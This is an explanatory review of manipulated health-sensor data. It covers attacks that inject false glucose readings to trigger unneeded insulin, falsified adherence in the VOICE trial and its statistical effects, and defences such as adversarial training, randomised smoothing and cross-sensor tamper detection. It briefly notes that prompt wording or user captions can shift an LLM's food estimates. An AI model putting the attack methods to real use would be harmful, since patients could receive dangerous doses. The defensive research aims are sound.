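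Someone could also edit a food photograph, generate a false one or add small computed changes like those described earlier. Li used genuine photographs, so those error rates don't cover altered ones. Wording can change an estimate even when the picture stays the same. In *A Japanese-Dietitian Prompt Systematically Shifts Portion Estimates in LLM-Based Nutrient Estimation*, Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026) report that portion estimates shifted when the prompt told the model to act as a Japanese dietitian. If an app passes a user's caption to the model, a misleading caption might shift the estimate too.

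### Under-reporting without a plan to deceive

Food records tend to understate how much people eat, even when nobody intends to deceive. People forget snacks, misjudge portions and prefer to present themselves well. *Validity and Feasibility of the Monitoring and Modeling Family Eating Dynamics System* notes that people with obesity and people who are dissatisfied with their bodies are more likely to under-report.

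Researchers know about the shortfall largely through doubly labelled water, a method that measures how much energy a person uses. The person drinks water containing rare, harmless forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The labelled hydrogen leaves the body as water, while the labelled oxygen leaves both as water and as carbon dioxide. The difference between the two rates shows how much carbon dioxide the person produced, and from that researchers calculate the energy used over a week or two. Intake then follows from

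$$\text{energy eaten} = \text{energy used} + \text{change in energy stored in the body}$$

If a person uses 2,500 kcal a day, keeps a steady weight and records 2,000 kcal, about 500 kcal a day is missing from the record. The calculation can't show whether the person underestimated every portion by a fifth, or recorded most meals accurately but concealed a 1,000 kcal takeaway every second evening. Many real cases probably lie between error and deliberate omission, such as a biscuit that someone half remembers and would rather not write down.

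People do not always under-report what they eat. Li lists results from four ways of recalling a day's food in the same Perth trial, and the average estimates were 101% to 115% of the weighed energy. The researchers had served the meals themselves, so participants had little reason or opportunity to hide what they ate. This fits the idea that much of the usual shortfall comes from food that people leave out, although the trial did not test this.

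### Checking a food record against the body

Doubly labelled water is much better at revealing a persistent gap than a single hidden meal. One hidden meal of 700 kcal in two weeks averages 50 kcal a day, or 2% of the energy used by the person in the example. If the measurement could be off by 5%, or 125 kcal a day, the meal would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

Weight is cheaper to measure but even less specific. A kilogram of body fat stores roughly 7,700 kcal, so a hidden 700 kcal meal equals about 90 grams of fat, less than a glass of water weighs. The same meal every day for a month might add a couple of kilograms, which a clinician would notice. But illness, medication, exercise and fluid retention also change weight.

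Glucose monitors have much better timing, with a reading about every five minutes. A sharp rise at 10 p.m. may reflect an unrecorded dessert, but it may also reflect stress, illness or, in someone with diabetes, a missed insulin dose. Cheese or nuts may barely raise glucose, and a well-timed insulin dose can flatten the rise from a large meal. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) examined exercise, alcohol and high-fat meals, and found that glucose predictions were highly uncertain in situations that matter for safety. If a model can't reliably predict glucose from known events, inferring an unknown meal from glucose readings is even harder.

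A clinician with all three measurements could become fairly confident that a patient regularly leaves food out of the diary, but would still have to ask what happened on a particular evening.

### Wrong advice about weight

Suppose a patient who wants to lose weight records 1,600 kcal a day but eats 2,200, which is what their body uses, so their weight doesn't change. A dietitian who trusts the record may conclude that 1,600 kcal keeps this patient's weight steady and recommend 1,200, intending a modest shortfall of 400 kcal a day. If the patient follows the advice exactly, the real shortfall is 1,000 kcal a day.

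Invented or exaggerated meals could hide undereating. A person with an eating disorder could appear to be eating enough while losing weight, and someone whose appetite has fallen on a weight-loss drug might not get help in time. A model that analyses meal photographs could cause the same mistake without any deception, because it tends to overestimate intake on days when people eat very little. Li warns that systematic errors could harm both groups and says the estimates should support a dietitian's assessment, not replace it. None of these detection or photograph studies tracked what happened in counselling, so the harm is inferred.

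### Meal data and insulin

People with type 1 diabetes can't make insulin and have to take it, usually with an extra dose for each meal based on its carbohydrate content. Suppose someone needs one unit for every 10 grams, and each unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. A meal with 80 grams of carbohydrate calls for eight units. If an app puts the meal at 100 grams, they take ten, and their glucose ends up 80 mg/dL lower than intended. If the intended level was 130 mg/dL, it would fall to 50, well below about 70, where low glucose becomes a concern.

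An error of that size is realistic. Seven of the eight models Li tested overestimated a day's carbohydrate by an average of 11% to 25%, and errors on individual days were often larger. The trial did not use the estimates for dosing.

Leaving a meal out has the opposite effect, since the person gets too little insulin and their glucose stays high. An invented meal is usually the more urgent danger because low glucose can cause a coma or death. *GlucOS* (2024) notes that insulin cannot be removed from the body after delivery. A wrist detector that triggered doses automatically would be risky even without an attacker, because about 22% of the detections in the test with 349 people were false. Each false detection would have triggered a dose of insulin for food the person had not eaten.

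A blood glucose controller can work without meal records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) describes one that infers meals from the glucose trace, and reports that it controls glucose as well as a person does without being told about meals. False glucose readings would still affect such a system, but a meal missing from a diary would not.

The published attacks changed glucose readings. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) used stored data from six people with type 1 diabetes to attack a model that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. They assumed the attacker could alter the glucose monitor's readings through a known Bluetooth weakness, and could see but not change the patient's carbohydrate entries. They aimed to make the model predict high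 glucose when the true level was normal or low, so that the app would recommend unnecessary insulin.

When the true level was normal and the patient was fasting, the attack succeeded 67.4% to 100% of the time, depending on the patient. After meals, the range was 44.2% to 97.9%. The attacker replaced the true readings with values that were already high, which helps explain these rates. The model made a reasonable prediction from false data, so the attack is closer to false data injection than to a small adversarial change. Elnawawy and colleagues measured the model's wrong predictions but did not simulate the resulting doses or their effect on a patient.

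*Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) also alters glucose values to make a prediction model fail. In its system, the patient approves each dose before the pump delivers it. The patient could refuse an absurd dose, but a patient who sees the same false readings may have no reason to refuse a plausible one. *ReLUSyn* (2021) targets a network that sets the dose directly from the last 37 glucose and insulin values, with no information about meals. The attacker tries to produce repeated doses just below the permitted maximum, which a limit on each dose would not stop.

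None of these three attacks altered a meal record, so they don't show the effect of a false carbohydrate entry. *GlucOS* considers an attacker who changes the meal itself, for example by serving someone a calculated amount of carbohydrate in a restaurant to influence their glucose and the insulin that follows. The sensor readings would all be accurate, so a check for tampered data would not detect the attack.

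## What false readings do to treatment and trials

A false reading about one patient can lead to a wrong dose or a missed phone call. When researchers in a trial average the readings of hundreds of people, false ones can hide a drug's benefit or make a useless programme look effective, and the mistake then affects patients who never took part.

### A drug that most people don't take

Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to a drug or a placebo and compares the average result in the two groups. The drug has an effect Δ in anyone who takes it, but only a share $a$ of the people assigned to it do so. If the others get no benefit, the trial measures an average effect of

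$$a \times \Delta + (1 - a) \times 0 = a\Delta$$

A tablet that lowers blood pressure by 10 points would appear to lower it by 3 if 30% of people took it.

Smaller effects are harder to tell apart from chance, so the trial needs more people. The number in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_1 + z_2)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much people's results vary, and the two $z$ values depend on the risks of a false positive and a missed effect that the researchers accept. For a 5% risk of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the $z$ values add up to 3.24. If $\sigma$ is 15 points, the trial needs about 47 people per group to detect a 10-point effect and about 525 to detect a 3-point effect. Because the formula squares the effect, the required number is multiplied by $1/a^2$, or about 11 when $a$ is 0.3.

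The calculation assumes that people who skip the drug get no benefit from it, that those who take it benefit as much as the others would have if they had taken it, and that nobody in the placebo group gets the drug elsewhere. It also assumes that the variation between people stays the same, although mixing takers and non-takers increases it slightly.

Penn State's course page *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* gives a formula that allows for people in the comparison group who start the treatment. It divides the original sample size by $(1 - R_O - R_I)^2$, where $R_O$ is the share who stop the treatment and $R_I$ is the share of the comparison group who start it. If 70% stop and nobody starts, the trial again needs 11 times as many people. If 10% of the comparison group also start, it needs 25 times as many. The review *Compliance in clinical trials* reports that the required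 sample doubles with 30% non-compliance and triples with 40%, close to the factors of 2.0 and 2.8 that $1/a^2$ gives.

People who don't follow the treatment may still get some benefit, perhaps because they take part of it. *The effect of poor compliance and treatment side effects on sample size* reports that in the Lipid Research Clinics Trial, non-compliers' cholesterol fell 35.2% as much as compliers' did. If the same held in the blood pressure example, the average effect would be 55% of Δ and the trial would need only about 3.3 times as many people.

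Untaken doses dilute a drug's measured effect, whatever the monitoring device records. A false record does further harm by hiding the problem from the researchers. Suppose they expect 90% of people to take the tablet because a device recorded that figure in an earlier study. They would enrol 58 people per group instead of the 47 needed if everyone took it. If only 30% take it, the trial has about a 19% chance of detecting the drug's effect, not the intended 90%, and the researchers would probably conclude that the drug doesn't work.

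*A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* suggests checking adherence partway through a trial and enrolling more people if it is low. But if participants are fooling the device used for the check, the researchers would see 90% adherence again and not enroll more people.

A diluted result can also favour a bad treatment. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. Suppose the old drug cures 80% of patients and the new one 70%, and the researchers will accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points. If only 30% of each group take their drug and the rest fare equally well in both groups, the difference shrinks from 10 points to 3, and researchers running a large enough trial could conclude that the worse drug is acceptable. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* warns that poor adherence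 usually makes such a conclusion more likely, and recommends measuring adherence objectively.

### Analysing only the recorded adherers

Researchers who suspect that some participants skipped the drug may analyse only those who appear to have taken it. This per-protocol analysis depends on an accurate record of who took the drug.

Suppose a device records 90 of 100 people as adherent, but only 30 took the drug, all of them among the 90. The average effect in the recorded adherers is

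$$\frac{30 \times \Delta + 60 \times 0}{90} = \frac{\Delta}{3}$$

Excluding the 10 people recorded as non-adherent raises the estimate only from 0.30Δ, the result of analysing everyone, to 0.33Δ. The researchers would believe they had measured the effect of taking the drug, but their estimate would be a third of the true figure. The estimate would be even lower if the 10 excluded people included some of the 30 who took the drug.

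Another method estimates the effect in "compliers", whom *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) defines as people who take the treatment if assigned to it and don't otherwise. When nobody in the comparison group can get the drug, researchers can divide the average effect in everyone by the share of the treatment group who took it. In the example, dividing 0.3Δ by the true share of 0.3 gives the correct answer, Δ, but dividing by the recorded share of 0.9 gives Δ/3 again.

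This method avoids comparing takers with non-takers, who may differ in ways that affect their health. But it can't make up for a trial that was too small, because dividing by 0.3 makes both the estimate and its uncertainty more than three times as large.

### The VOICE trial

The clearest real case of high recorded adherence but low drug use comes from HIV prevention. In *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women*, Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues (2015) report the results of VOICE, a trial that enrolled 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of five daily treatments: tablets of the antiviral drug tenofovir, Truvada tablets (tenofovir plus a second drug), placebo tablets, a vaginal gel containing tenofovir, or a placebo gel. The women had an HIV test every month.

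The researchers asked about use in monthly interviews and in private computer questionnaires, and counted the tablets and gel applicators the women returned. They also stored blood samples every three months and later tested a random selection for tenofovir.

| | Tenofovir tablets | Combined tablets | Tenofovir gel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use reported in interviews | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Use estimated from returned products | 84% | 88% | 83% |
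| Blood samples containing the drug | 30% | 29% | 25% |
| New HIV infections per 100 women per year, drug | 6.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| New HIV infections per 100 women per year, placebo | 4.2 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.49 (0.97 to 2.29) | 1.04 (0.73 to 1.49) | 0.85 (0.61 to 1.21) |

A hazard ratio below 1 means that fewer women became infected on the drug than on the placebo. All three intervals include 1, so none of the treatments clearly reduced infections. An independent board recommended stopping the tenofovir tablets and the gel early because neither had any prospect of success. In each of the three drug groups, at least half of the women tested had no tenofovir in any of their blood samples.

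Low use could explain this result even if the drugs work well. Marrazzo and colleagues cite a trial among couples in which one partner had HIV, where the tablets reduced infections by about two-thirds. If the combined tablets did the same for 29% of the women in VOICE and nothing for the rest, infections would fall by about 19%, for a hazard ratio of 0.81. The trial's confidence interval includes both 0.81 and 1, which would mean no effect. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 900 infections to have a 90% chance of detecting a 19% reduction, and VOICE recorded a total of 121 in the combined-tablet and placebo-tablet groups.

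The real reduction may have been smaller still. The women most likely to have the drug in their blood were over 25, were married or had several children. In the placebo groups, such women had a lower risk of HIV, so the drug mostly reached those who were already less likely to be infected.

For the same reason, researchers can't simply compare women who used the drug with women who didn't. Among women given the tenofovir gel, those with the drug in their blood at their first quarterly visit went on to have 1.9 HIV infections per 100 women per year, compared with 6.1 among the others. The gap remained after Marrazzo and colleagues adjusted for age, marriage and similar characteristics. But they could not measure how often each woman was exposed to HIV, so the gel may not have caused the whole difference.

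Low use can also make a drug look safer than it is. Raised blood creatinine, a possible sign of kidney trouble, occurred in 1.3% of women assigned to the combined tablets and 0.2% of those assigned to placebo tablets. If only about 30% took the drug and it caused the whole difference, the increase among those women would have been nearly 4 percentage points instead of 1.1.

### How the records in VOICE went wrong

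van der Straten, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures*, compared the records of individual women with their drug tests. They had product counts for 305 women assigned to active tablets. According to the counts, 280 of them (92%) had used more than three-quarters of their tablets, but only 94 of the 280, or 34%, had tenofovir in their blood. These figures are very close to the 90% and one-third in the example above. Four of the 25 women with low counts also had the drug in their blood, so excluding everyone with a poor record would have removed some real users.

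Even the 34% is a generous estimate of proper use, because the women were meant to take the tablets every day and the test could detect a single dose taken in the past week.

Admissions of non-use were far more reliable than claims of use. In interviews, 11 women said they had taken no tablets in the past week, and none had the drug in their blood. Of the 295 who said they had taken at least one dose, 197 had no detectable drug. Combining the interviews, computer questionnaires and product counts hardly helped. A model using all three would give a non-user a higher suspicion score than a user only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

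According to van der Straten and colleagues, interviews in related studies indicated that women joined and stayed in VOICE for the health care and regular HIV testing but were afraid of the products. They probably hid their low use to stay in the trial. Counsellors had tried to encourage honesty by not judging women who missed doses. In FEM-PrEP, a similar trial that also found no protection, women feared that the researchers would remove them if they told the truth.

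The share of blood samples that contained none of the drug fits the same explanation. *Synthesis of protective oral PrEP adherence levels in cisgender women* gives 19% for two trials in which the tablets protected people, 64% for FEM-PrEP and 71% for VOICE. The trials recruited different people in different places, so adherence may not explain all of the difference in results.

Blood tests can also overstate adherence because, like the urine tests for tuberculosis drugs, they cover only a short period. Plasma tenofovir levels may reflect just the last few days, according to *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*. Many people's adherence also changes during a trial. In a FEM-PrEP sample of 150 women described in *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial*, drug levels fluctuated over time in 60%, so using a single share $a$ of "takers"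 is a simplification.

VOICE is evidence that many people will create a false record of adherence when they have a reason to, and that the record can mislead researchers for years. Its participants did not wear devices to track their doses, so it doesn't show how many people would do the same with a watch. Throwing away a month's tablets before a clinic visit takes a few minutes, while fooling a gesture detector would require a false movement every day. Marrazzo and colleagues conclude that trials need measures that are "not easily manipulated by participants", such as tests of drug levels during the trial.

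### When only one group hides its behaviour

The comparison between groups in VOICE was still fair despite the false reports. The women did not know whether they had the drug or a placebo, and about 90% in every group reported use. The main result came from HIV tests, which did not depend on what the women said. False readings are more dangerous to a trial when they measure its outcome and participants know which group they are in.

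A hypothetical trial pays 100 smokers when their wristbands record no smoking for a week, and gives another 100 smokers the same wristbands without payment. A quarter of the smokers in the paid group take the band off to smoke, and the software counts the gap as smoke-free. The table gives the number of smoke-free people per 100 in three versions of the trial.

| | Really smoke-free, paid | Really smoke-free, unpaid | Recorded smoke-free, paid | Recorded smoke-free, unpaid | True difference | Recorded difference |
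|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment has no effect, only the paid group hides smoking | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Payment works, only the paid group hides smoking | 40 | 20 | 55 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Payment works, both groups hide smoking equally | 40 | 20 | 55 | 40 | 20 | 15 |

If the paid and unpaid groups hide smoking at the same rate, the trial underestimates a real effect but does not create a false one. If only the paid group hides it, payments that change nothing appear to double the number of people who quit. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one trial in 500, so the researchers would have strong statistical grounds to believe the payments worked.

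A larger trial makes the problem worse because it can detect smaller differences, including false ones. With 100 people per group and no real effect, 13 of the 80 smokers in the paid group (16%) would have to hide their smoking to produce a statistically significant result. With 1,000 per group, 37 of 800 (less than 5%) would be enough. Similarly, *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* reports that if more people in one group than the other get the other group's treatment, this can shrink or exaggerate the effect, and enrolling more people does not solve it.

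Shun-Shin and Francis (2013), in *Why Even More Clinical Research Studies May Be False*, modelled a related error by researchers, in which a well-meaning doctor who expects a treatment to work reclassifies patients whose results look wrong. In studies with 200 patients per group, reclassifying five was enough to turn most neutral results positive. Their model did not cover deception by participants, but the same changes to outcomes would affect the analysis in the same way, whoever made them.

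The bias can also favor the unpaid group. Unpaid participants have less reason to keep the band on, so they may leave it off more often. If the software counts those gaps as smoke-free, it will overstate quitting in the unpaid group, and payments that work could look useless. Paying both groups the same amount to wear the band would reduce the difference in wear time, but the paid group would still have a reason to hide smoking.

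### False readings in an adaptive programme

Most trials calculate their results at the end, but a just-in-time adaptive intervention acts on its readings within minutes. Suppose an app for people quitting smoking sends a breathing exercise when its sensors detect stress. One evening, a stressed patient gives his wristband to a relaxed friend and goes out for a cigarette. The app detects a calm person and sends nothing, so the patient misses the support he needed. The app then records two smoke-free hours, so the stored data wrongly show a calm person who did well without help.

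If the software follows fixed rules, the false reading may do no further harm unless a clinician later uses the record. Software that learns from its results would treat the evening as evidence that sending nothing works.

A learning system can appear to improve while its results get worse. Suppose it chooses between sending a patient a text message and having a counsellor call him. He smokes after 60 of every 100 texts and 40 of every 100 calls, so calls work better. But he hides half of the cigarettes that follow a text, because he knows that a detected one will bring a call. The software therefore records smoking after only 30 of every 100 texts, compared with 40 of every 100 calls. As it switches from calls to texts, recorded smoking falls from 40% to 30% while real smoking rises from 40% to 60%. With fewer calls, it also collects less of the data that could correct the error.

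Similar false responses could mislead researchers who test individual prompts. In a micro-randomised trial, software repeatedly decides at random whether to send the same person a support prompt, then measures what happens soon afterwards. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) describes the effect of interest, the "excursion effect", as the expected difference in that short-term outcome between sending and withholding a prompt, given the person's recent history and availability. Randomisation makes the moments with and without a prompt comparable, but it can't ensure that people are equally honest in both. If a prompt reminds a smoker of the wristband and he takes it off before lighting up, the prompt will appear to have prevented a cigarette.

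Researchers could treat the hours without the band as missing data instead of counting them as smoke-free. Yu and Qian (2024), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials*, warn that unworn sensors and missed questionnaires can bias the estimated effect. They propose a correction that uses one model of when data go missing and another of the likely outcomes, and works if either model is right. They applied it to data from HeartSteps, a trial that encouraged physical activity.

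The correction assumes that the data are "missing at random", meaning that the recorded information accounts for any link between the gaps and the missing outcomes. A smoker who removes the band because he is about to smoke would often break this assumption. The method also treats the remaining readings as true, so it would not correct for a band worn by somebody else.

### Simulated patients and real ones

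The most direct study of wrong readings in a learning programme, *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023), simulated people using an app that encourages walking. At each of up to 50 decision points, the simulated person was either stressed or not, and the software sent no message, a general message or a message tailored to one of those two states. A tailored message that matched the person's state added up to 200 steps, a general one added up to 50, and a mismatched one added none. Every message also made the person less responsive to later ones.

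Each mismatched message also raised the risk that the person would later abandon the programme, and three in a row at the start were enough to make them quit.

Karine and colleagues trained two kinds of learning software with different rates of error in detecting stress. When the software received only the most likely state, and that was wrong about 40% of the time, its messages added roughly half as many steps as those from software that knew the true state. Short-term step counts would have hidden part of the problem. With a 41% error rate, a message tailored to the detected state still added as many as 118 steps on average (59% of 200), more than twice as many as a general message, but repeated mistakes risked driving the person away.

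The software did better when it received the probability of stress instead of just "stressed" or "not stressed". When the probability was close to 50%, the software often sent nothing, which avoided a mismatch. With a 17% error rate, using the probability added more than 500 steps per simulated person. The advantage was clear up to an error rate of about 30% but had disappeared at 41%.

These figures don't estimate what would happen to real patients, because Karine and colleagues chose the rules for boredom and quitting, and the software trained on at least 1,000 simulated courses of treatment, far more than one patient could provide. The step counts were always correct, so the study tested the effect of choosing the wrong message but not the effect of recording a false response.

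The simulated errors were also random, and the probabilities accurately reflected how uncertain each reading was. Deception could produce a wrong reading with high confidence. If a patient's calm friend wears the band, the software may correctly estimate a 95% probability that the wearer is calm. Using that probability would not make the software more cautious about the patient.

Trials with patients have so far documented only parts of how a false reading could lead to harm, and none of them involved deliberate deception. In the trial by Vinci and colleagues, a sensor fault held back support. In the trial by Horvath and colleagues, early detections set the timing of later messages. Neither trial measured whether a false record led the software to choose worse support, or whether patients smoked more as a result.

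## Making the recognition model harder to fool

Developers can help a recogniser withstand altered signals by training the model differently, averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the signal, or running a second program that looks for tampering. Researchers have tested these defences on recognisers of walking, jogging, stress and heartbeats. The studies described here did not include detectors of pill-taking, eating or smoking, so the value of these defences in treatment is still an inference.

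### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest total loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the perturbation budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,\,y)}\ \max_{|\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon}\ J_\theta(x+\delta,\ y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The software takes a batch of labelled windows, computes the most damaging change it can find for each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered windows, which keep their true labels. It then computes new changes, because the adjusted model has different weak points. If finding each change takes ten gradient steps, a round of training needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The finished model uses no more battery than an ordinary one.

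Making a model harder to fool may make it less accurate on ordinary data. The simple eating detector described earlier gave each of 384 readings a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. The most an attacker can lower its score is the budget times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs, or 0.384 with a budget of 0.05. A detector that used only the 60 most informative readings, with weights of 0.05, would have a sum of 3 instead of 7.68. The attacker could lower its score by only 0.15, so it would still flag an eating window that scored 0.3 before the attack. But it would ignore 324 readings that each carried a little evidence, so it would probably make more mistakes on ordinary windows.

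The adversarial training in *Adar* had this kind of drawback. Sah and Ghasemzadeh report in the abstract that it made their neural network 49.1% more robust to altered examples "in the worst case" but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by 13.2%. The abstract does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, and Sah's blog post gives only the direction of each change.

If the attacked network started at 3.4% accuracy, a gain of 49.1 percentage points would bring it to 52.5%, while a relative gain of 49.1% would bring it to only 5.1%. The loss is similar either way, from 95.1% on clean data to 81.9% if measured in percentage points or 82.5% if relative. Percentage points seem more likely, because a network that was still wrong 95% of the time would hardly count as more robust.

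Even if the figures are percentage points, the training helps more than it hurts only when attacks are common. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the windows, the gain on those windows outweighs the loss on the rest when $49.1q > 13.2(1-q)$, or when $q$ exceeds about 21%. A clinic might still accept the loss at a lower share if the attacked windows were the ones that mattered most.

Adversarial training could reduce accuracy enough to make a detector of rare behaviours unusable. If it lowered the specificity of the pill detector in the earlier example by 13.2 points, from 99% to 85.8%, false detections would rise from about 58 a day to about 818.

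Sah and Ghasemzadeh applied adversarial training to the 561 summary features, not to the signal itself, so their result doesn't show how well this training protects a model from someone who alters the sensor's readings.

### Attacks that the training left out

A model trained to resist one attack may still fail against another. *RobustSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) describes the difficulties of training Wi-Fi activity recognition models on altered examples. A developer doesn't know how much an attacker will alter the signal, and training for a wide range of alteration sizes takes a long time. The altered examples can also keep the model from learning its original task well. This adversarial training improved the Wi-Fi models only marginally.

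RobustSense instead trains the model to give similar answers for clean and altered versions of the same window. For example, the model might put the probability of walking at 90% for the clean window, 80% for a copy with random noise and 10% for a copy with a computed change. The average is 60%, and training penalises the model for each answer's distance from that average and for wrong answers on the clean window. Yang and colleagues report that this improved accuracy under attack and on ordinary data, so the loss of clean accuracy in *Adar* may be avoidable.

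However, the attacks that RobustSense was built to resist take only one gradient step, sometimes with random noise added. Since many-step attacks did far better than single-step ones in *STAR-RL*, resisting a one-step attack is weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker.

Motion data also make it hard to choose a sensible budget. For one pair of activities in WISDM, a phone dataset, the two closest recordings were only 0.003 apart on a normalised scale, according to workshop slides titled *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*. With a budget larger than that gap, adversarial training would push the model to give the same label to recordings of two different activities.

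Ordinary distance, which compares signals reading by reading, can also make a harmless delay look like a large change. If a patient raises a hand half a second later than usual, nearly every reading in the window differs, although the gesture is the same. The slides describe a training method called RO-TS that shifts and stretches signals in time to line them up before comparing them. This might suit eating and pill-taking, which people do at different speeds, but the slides include no test on those gestures.

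### A guarantee for small changes

Adversarial training gives no proof that a cleverer attack will fail. Randomised smoothing does, for changes below a certain size. The software makes many copies of a window, adds random noise to every reading in each copy, and has the model classify them all. The most common label becomes the answer, and no change to the window smaller than $R$ can alter it:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

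Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and $p_B$ is the probability that it receives the second most common. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. $R$ is the limit on the size of the whole change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values.

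If $\sigma$ is 0.25, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The formula is easiest to understand with two labels and a flat boundary between them. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "eating" side, the clean window is 1.28 standard deviations of noise from the boundary, and an attacker has to move the window that far to change the majority label. If the boundary has any other shape but the percentages are the same, the attacker has to move the window at least as far.

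A change of 0.32 is very small for motion data. Spread evenly over 384 readings, it allows about 0.016 per reading, less than 1% of a range from −1 to 1. The smallest budget in Sah and Ghasemzadeh's transfer experiments was 0.1 per reading, which would allow a total change of 1.96 in such a window, about six times $R$. To cover that change with the same percentages, a developer would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which would obscure the signal.

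The software can only estimate $p_A$ by trying noisy copies, which limits the guarantee further. If 100 copies all receive the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.933. With two labels, that gives an $R$ of about 0.38. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, $R$ rises to about 0.62, but a watch that starts a new window every 1.28 seconds would have to run its model 2.8 million times an hour instead of 2,800. Few watch batteries could support that, so the calculation would probably have to move to a phone or server.

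The guarantee also applies to wrong answers. If the model mistakes brushing teeth for eating, smoothing may ensure only that a small change does not correct the mistake. Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but can hide a brief gesture, so the detector may miss more events.

Other guarantees cover changes to a window's statistics, up to a limit. The workshop slides describe a method that finds a safe limit for changes to the average reading, then uses that limit to derive limits for other features.

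A guarantee about small changes does not protect against a patient who mimes taking a pill. It covers only slightly altered versions of a given recording, and a mimed gesture is a new recording. If shaking a phone changes each of 384 readings by 0.3, the total change is 5.9, about 18 times the $R$ in the example. Smoothing could also help a skilled imitator. If the false gesture comes within $R$ of a genuine one that the model labels as a dose, the false one is guaranteed to get the same label.

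The guarantee also doesn't help when a patient leaves the watch in a drawer, because the model already correctly classifies the watch as not moving. Retraining on recordings of people who tried to cheat, as Saeb and colleagues did, deals with imitation more directly.

### Checking one sensor against another

A heartbeat produces an electrical signal and a rise in blood pressure, so an attacker who changes only one of the two measurements may leave a mismatch. *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems* (Cai and Venkatasubramanian, 2018) describes a detector that checks the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, for tampering by comparing it with a continuous blood-pressure signal.

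The software plots the patient's ECG and blood pressure against each other in three-second windows, which produces looping patterns. For each patient, it learns from ten minutes of matching signals and from false pairs that combine the patient's blood pressure with other people's ECGs. It then flags any new window that looks more like the false pairs than the matching ones.

Cai and Venkatasubramanian assume that the attacker can replace the ECG but cannot alter the blood-pressure signal, and has no earlier recordings of the patient. They simulated the attack with stored recordings from 33 people, some healthy and some with irregular heart rhythms. The detector caught 98.86% of windows containing ECGs from people outside its training data, and 98.23% of artificial ECGs that matched the patient's usual heart rate and wave shapes. The artificial beats were presumably out of time with the blood-pressure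 signal.

When there was no attack, the detector wrongly flagged 3.78% of three-second windows. Cai and Venkatasubramanian consider a few false alarms better than a missed attack, but with 1,200 windows an hour, this rate would produce about 45 false alarms an hour. The rate was higher for people aged 56 and over (4.2%) than for younger adults (2.9%).

Requiring three flagged windows in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 15 hours if the errors were independent, but errors with a common cause, such as a loose sensor, would not be independent. The rule would also miss any attack shorter than nine seconds.

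*Combating False Data Injection Attacks on Human-Centric Sensing Applications* (Xin, Phoha and Salekin, 2022) studies an attacker who splices other people's recordings into a patient's data. In one scenario, a malicious app adds jogging to a diabetes patient's record, so a caregiver overestimates how much the patient exercises. The attacker knows nothing about the patient or the recognition system but has a large collection of recordings from other people. The altered data must also pass a program that continually checks whether they resemble the device owner's.

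Splicing in more false data makes the recogniser more likely to report jogging, but also makes the signal look less like its owner's. Xin and colleagues found that replacing 50% to 60% of the signal was highly effective against both programs. Smoothing the joins between real and false data did not improve the deception.

The Siamese-MIL detector cuts a signal into segments and compares them in pairs. It reports an attack if at least one pair seems to come from two different people, so it needs no earlier recording of the wearer. Its developers tested it on walking data from 96 people, recordings of 51 people doing four activities, and pulse signals from 15 people in a stress experiment. They kept each person's data in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and varied the share of the signal that was false from 10% to 90%.

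The average F1 score was 92.66%. This score combines the share of attacks the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Half of the samples in the experiment contained false data, but false data would be far rarer in practice. A detector that found 93% of spliced samples and wrongly flagged 7% of clean ones would get about the same F1 score in a test with this even split. If one sample in 1,000 were spliced, this detector would raise about 75 false alarms for every attack it found.

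### Finding the compromised device

If a patient wears several devices, a clinic needs to know which one to replace. The 2023 preprint *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* describes a method that leaves out each device in turn and checks whether the model's output changes. If the model classifies someone as running with high confidence, but that confidence drops without the ankle data, the ankle device may be the source of the false data.

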